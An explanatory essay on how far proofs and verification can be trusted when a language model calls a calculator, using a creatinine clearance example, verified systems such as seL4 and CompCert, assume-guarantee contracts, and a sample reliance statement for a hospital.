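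*Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, by Walfish and Blumberg, doesn't assume that the prover follows the protocol, but it states that the verifier has to know the program, the purported output, and the input or a fingerprint of it. The paper's examples include database queries and scientific simulations, where the client usually knows all three.

When a language model calls a calculator, the roles are reversed:

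| | Verifiable computation | Language model with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A client that knows the program and the input | A model that may have misread the input or chosen the wrong formula |
| Who computes | A worker that may be faulty or dishonest | A short program that people can review |
| What a proof of the calculation adds | A reason to accept an output the client could not afford to recompute | Very little, unless the program runs on someone else's computer |

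A hospital that attached such a proof to its Cockcroft-Gault function would be checking the step it had least reason to doubt.

Some recent systems assume that the component asking the questions may be unreliable. Kirsch intends hurdy-gurdy for a language model that "chooses questions and routes but can take no unchecked step". The checks start after the model has chosen its question, so they can't show that it chose the question the user had in mind.

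### Proving which model ran

The same techniques can prove that a particular language model produced a reply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that does this for open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters. The statement it proves includes a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights, the rules for sampling and stopping, the prompt, the reply's tokens, and a random number from the client. A valid proof establishes that this model, given this prompt and these rules, generates exactly these tokens.

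Ordinary inference is unsuitable for such a statement because its rounding can vary from run to run. Solberg therefore converts each model to an integer version in which every rounding step has a fixed definition. For Qwen2.5-32B and 4,096 tokens, generating the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

The stopping rule has to be part of the statement. Without it, every beginning of a valid reply would also be a valid reply, and a server could cut "Reduce the dose only if he is dehydrated" after the third word. The client also has to trust three things:

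- the published fingerprints of the weights and of the model's other constants, which must not come from the server;
- its own conversion of the text into tokens, including any instructions that the server put before the prompt;
- its own random number, which determines the sampling.

None of this shows whether the reply is right. If the model takes last month's creatinine level of 1.1 from the patient's note and puts it into a tool call, Sable can prove that the model generated the call, but not that the value is current. Solberg reports measured accuracy separately. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token first as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models score within 1.7 points of the originals on GSM8K.

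A proof of inference can still help a designer who relies on a measured error rate. If tests show that a model misreads 0.5% of operands, that figure applies only while that model is in use. With a hosted model, the hospital normally has to trust the provider's claim that it is running the model that was tested. Sable could replace that claim with a proof if the hospital had tested the integer version.

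A weaker proof may not protect an operand at all. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a system for commercial models whose weights are secret. It checks random samples of the computation and is meant to catch a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model. At the default settings, the provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Changing an operand from 48 to 84 kg would alter far fewer tokens. Song lists detecting such small changes and verifying the results of external tools as non-goals, so a reply with a valid proof could contain a wrong number from a faulty calculator.

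### How seL4, CompCert and LARA state their assumptions

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 operating system kernel does what its formal specification describes. They also listed their assumptions: that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management, and hardware were correct. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein used translation validation to show that the compiled kernel matches the C code, which removed the compiler from the list. An explicit list makes this kind of progress possible because later researchers can see which assumption to work on.

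The proof assumes nothing about the programs that call the kernel, so it covers every request they could make, including malicious ones. But if a program has the right to stop a task and names the wrong one, a correct kernel will stop that task.

CompCert, Xavier Leroy's verified C compiler, assumes that the source program has no undefined behaviour, such as dividing an integer by zero or reading past the end of an array. Leroy's theorem then guarantees that the compiled program behaves in a way that the C language allows for the source. If the source program does have undefined behaviour, the theorem guarantees nothing, and CompCert need not give a warning.

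seL4 is the better example for a calculator that takes its inputs from a language model. The calculator's specification should define a result for every possible input, including a refusal for a creatinine level of zero. A specification that assumed a positive creatinine level would guarantee nothing when the model made an obvious mistake such as supplying zero.

LARA goes further in describing the gap between an ordinary sentence and its formal version. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) presents it as a language for recording scientific claims with their evidence and any objections. A deterministic checker gives each claim a status, such as "justified", "defeated", or "gap" if the support is incomplete. A claim has two versions, for example the sentence "The patient's clearance is below the alarm limit" and the formula 25.24 < 30. The checker can confirm the inequality, but a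 person must judge whether the formula expresses the sentence. LARA records who linked the two and whether anyone has reviewed the link.

He and Liu list nine trusted components:

1. the code that decodes a submitted file
2. the routine that decides whether two formal statements are the same
3. the checker for evidence and arguments
4. the checker for policies, which set out what counts as support
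5. the checker for objections
6. the registry of certificate checkers
7. the compiler
8. the program that computes each status
9. the error messages that locate a rejected step

They separate this trusted code from trusted inputs, including the vocabulary and the policy, which the submitted arguments can use but can't change. The distinction is useful for a calculator too, because different people are responsible for the code and the inputs. A programmer can find a bug in the code that compares a patient's weight with his ideal weight, but a pharmacist or a doctor should decide whether the adjusted weight includes 40% of the excess and whether the alarm limit is 30.

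According to He and Liu, the checker doesn't establish that the evidence is accurate, that the policy is suitable or that a formula matches its sentence. They also disclose that their Lean proofs concern one version of the checker, while users run another, written in Haskell. The two versions gave identical reports on 673 ordinary test inputs and 66 malformed ones, which is good evidence but, as they acknowledge, doesn't prove that the two always agree.

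When a program sets aside a doubtful measurement, it may also remove the only objection to another claim, which then looks justified. LARA reports such a claim as "evidence-blocked", and this rule applies directly to medical records. Suppose a hospital's software uses the most recent creatinine level that passes its checks, and it rejects the newest result of 1.4 because the unit is missing. The software then uses last month's 1.1 and calculates the patient's clearance as 32.12 mL/min instead of 25.24, without a warning. If the newest value fails a check, the software should refuse to calculate.

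### Where verified systems have failed

Assumptions of this kind do fail in practice. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, describes tests of C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs without undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 compiler bugs.

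Researchers found six cases in which the CompCert compiler silently produced a wrong program. In one, a function compared −1 with a value that was always 0 or 1. Since −1 is smaller than either, the function should always have returned 1, but the compiled version returned 0 because it treated −1 as a very large positive number. All six bugs were in the unverified front end, which translated the C source before passing it to the verified part of the compiler. Leroy later extended the proof to cover this kind of conversion.

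Two further bugs arose instead because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the numbers an instruction can hold. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold anything below −32,768. The proof was valid for the processor as described. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. After about six years of processor time on CompCert, Yang and colleagues had found no wrong translations in the verified middle part of the compiler, where the other compilers had many bugs.

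Pedro Fonseca and colleagues obtained a similar result in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers cooperate to store data or coordinate their work. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the defect lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and the clients | 11 |
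| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

A bug in Verdi's data store is particularly relevant to tool calls. The code that packed and unpacked requests did not handle special characters properly, so part of a client's value could be read as a separate command. The verified protocol would then correctly carry out a command the client did not intend.

A proof assistant can also display a correct theorem incorrectly. Freek Wiedijk studied this problem in *Pollack-Inconsistency*, named after Randy Pollack, who had asked how anyone can know what a proof assistant has proved. If a proof assistant lets a user define a constant that has the value 3 but is displayed as "2", the kernel can correctly prove a theorem that appears on the screen as 1 + 2 = 4. The defect is in the code that prints theorems, so improving the kernel would not fix it.

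Wiedijk's test is to feed the printed statement back into the system and check whether it is read back as the same statement. Several well-known proof assistants failed. A hospital can test its display similarly, by having a program read the number, the unit and the patient's name from the finished screen and compare them with what the calculator returned.

These studies show where defects lay in a handful of systems, mostly more than ten years ago, but they do not measure how common defects are in verified software. They found no bugs in the verified parts, which still supports the use of proofs. For a calculator, the corresponding places to look for defects are the code that unpacks a tool call, the description of each database field, and the template that prints the answer.

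### Assume-guarantee contracts

Many of these defects arose because one component relied on something that another did not provide. Engineers can look for such mismatches with assume-guarantee contracts, which grew out of work on parallel programs by Cliff Jones and others around 1980. A contract for a component is a pair (A, G), where A is what the component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees if A holds.

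Take a database query that supplies a calculator. The query assumes A₁, that every entry in the record has a unit and a date. It guarantees G₁, that it returns the latest creatinine level in mg/dL. The calculator assumes A₂, that it receives a creatinine level in mg/dL, and guarantees G₂, that it returns the clearance for that level. Since G₁ implies A₂, the two contracts can be joined:

A₁ ⇒ G₁ ⇒ A₂ ⇒ G₂.

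If the record's entries have units and dates, the calculator returns the clearance for the latest creatinine level. But if the query guarantees only "the number in the creatinine field", its guarantee G₁ no longer implies the calculator's assumption A₂. An engineer can see this problem on paper, before a value of 124 µmol/L reaches the calculator as 124 mg/dL.

Contracts also show when one component can safely replace another. The replacement must assume no more than the original and guarantee no less. A hospital that replaces the liver score MELD-Na with MELD 3.0 breaks this rule because the newer score also needs the patient's sex and albumin level, so the query has to change too.

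If the model's guarantee assumes correct results from the calculator, and the calculator's guarantee assumes correct operands from the model, combining the two establishes nothing. Taking the calls in order, as in Mohsenvand's proof, removes this circularity because each call then relies only on earlier ones.

Under the contracts Kirsch uses in hurdy-gurdy, a chain of translations preserves only the values that every step preserves. Likewise, in a medical calculation, if the query returns a creatinine level without its date, no later step can show the doctor how old the result is.

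If a language model's contract guarantees nothing, the designer must ensure that no other component's assumptions depend on the model, which is the same as keeping the model outside the trusted computing base. If that isn't possible, the contract must guarantee a measured rate, such as "reads the weight correctly in 99.5% of notes like those tested". The designer then includes the failure rate in the error bound for the whole system.

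### A reliance statement for the creatinine clearance

A reliance statement collects these contracts in one place and adds the evidence for each. Song tags every technical claim in *FlashProve-Next* as, for example, a definition, a proof, a measurement, an assumption or an open question. A reliance statement can usefully do the same, so that readers see at once which claims rest only on an assumption.

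The following statement is for an invented hospital. A doctor has the 87-year-old's record open and asks how well his kidneys are working. The language model picks a calculation from a fixed list. Ordinary code fetches the operands from the record and runs the calculator, and a template displays the result. The overall guarantee is:

*Any estimated creatinine clearance on the screen equals the hospital's written Cockcroft-Gault rule, applied to the latest values in the open record and rounded to two decimals.*

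The evidence column lists what the hospital would have to collect.

| Component | What is assumed | Evidence | What it guarantees | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record | Staff and laboratory entered true values for the right patient | **Assumed**, with a yearly audit of a sample | Every value has a unit and a date | No number; the screen names the missing item |
| Query and parser | The descriptions of the database fields are right | **Reviewed** and **tested**, including patients with two creatinine levels | The latest value of each operand, in the unit the calculator expects, with its date | No number, and no use of an older value instead |
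| Language model | Nothing | **Measured**: how often it picks the calculation the doctor wanted | Nothing | If its choice isn't on the list, the doctor chooses from a menu |
| Written rule | The formula suits this patient, whose creatinine level is stable | **Reviewed**: a pharmacist has compared it with the published source | One definite result or refusal for every input | No number if recent creatinine levels differ too much |
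| Calculator | The language runtime, operating system and processor work | **Reviewed** and **tested**, with patients above and below their ideal weight | The result of the written rule for the inputs received | No number for inputs outside the permitted ranges |
| Scaffolding | The network and message software deliver data unchanged | **Tested** with requests for many patients at once | Operands and result belong to the open record | No number if the patient identifiers differ |
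| Template and display | The browser and the screen work | **Tested** by reading finished screens back | The result with its unit, the rule's name, the patient's name and the operands | No number |

For this patient, the screen shows 25.24 mL/min with its label and the operands.

If the model picks a liver score instead, the screen shows a liver score, labelled as such. The doctor hasn't received what he asked for, but the guarantee still holds, since it covers only numbers labelled as creatinine clearance. The model is therefore outside the trusted computing base. A stronger guarantee, that the number is the one the doctor asked for, would put the model back inside it. The hospital could avoid this by giving the doctor a button for each calculation.

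Some assumptions remain after all the contracts have been joined, because no component guarantees them. The record might be wrong, for example because a nurse typed 84 kg instead of 48. The formula might also be unsuitable for the patient. Cockcroft-Gault assumes a stable creatinine level and overestimates kidney function when the level is rising quickly. The written rule checks part of this assumption by comparing recent results, but this is impossible for a patient with only one result. The hospital must then decide whether to refuse the calculation or display the assumption next to the number.

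The statement also has to name the version of each component. Replacing the language model doesn't affect the guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the model, but the hospital should measure again how often the model picks the right calculation. Changing a database field does affect the guarantee, even if the calculator is unchanged.

Refusing also has a downside. Every row except the model's can end with no number, and the guarantee would hold even if the system never displayed one. The hospital should therefore measure how often the system refuses, and for which patients. If patients without a recent weight in the record are mostly frail people who can't stand on a scale, the system will refuse most often for the people who need the estimate.

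### Promising only a conditional result

A hospital without reliable structured records may have no choice but to let the model read the note. The guarantee above is then out of reach, unless the hospital accepts a measured error rate in place of the query's contract. But it can promise less and keep the model outside the trusted computing base. The screen would show:

*For a man aged 87, 163 cm tall and weighing 48 kg, with a serum creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the Cockcroft-Gault rule gives 25.24 mL/min.*

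If the model misreads the creatinine level as 1.1, the screen still shows a true sentence, with 1.1 mg/dL and 32.12 mL/min. The guarantee now depends on the written rule, the calculator, the scaffolding and the display, but not on the component that read the note. It is conditional, like CompCert's guarantee, but here the reader sees the condition every time.

The display must take the operands from the calculator's own inputs. If the model writes them, the screen could show 1.4 next to a result calculated from 1.1. The display must also show every operand, including defaults the system filled in. A creatinine level should appear with its date and the sentence it came from. If the calculator used an adjusted weight, the display should show that weight too.

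A conditional result doesn't make the patient any safer unless somebody checks the condition. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model misreads an operand in 2% of notes and doctors notice 80% of those errors on the screen. In 10,000 notes, 200 results would have a wrong operand and doctors would act on 40 of them, yet the hospital would have kept its promise every time. A conditional promise is therefore better suited to a doctor who knows the patient and needs one number than to a system that processes thousands of notes overnight.

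The condition can also get lost later. If the software saves only "creatinine clearance 25.24 mL/min" in the patient's record, a program that calculates drug doses will treat the number as a fact about the patient. The hospital can prevent this by storing the operands with the result and letting other programs use the result only after somebody has confirmed the operands.
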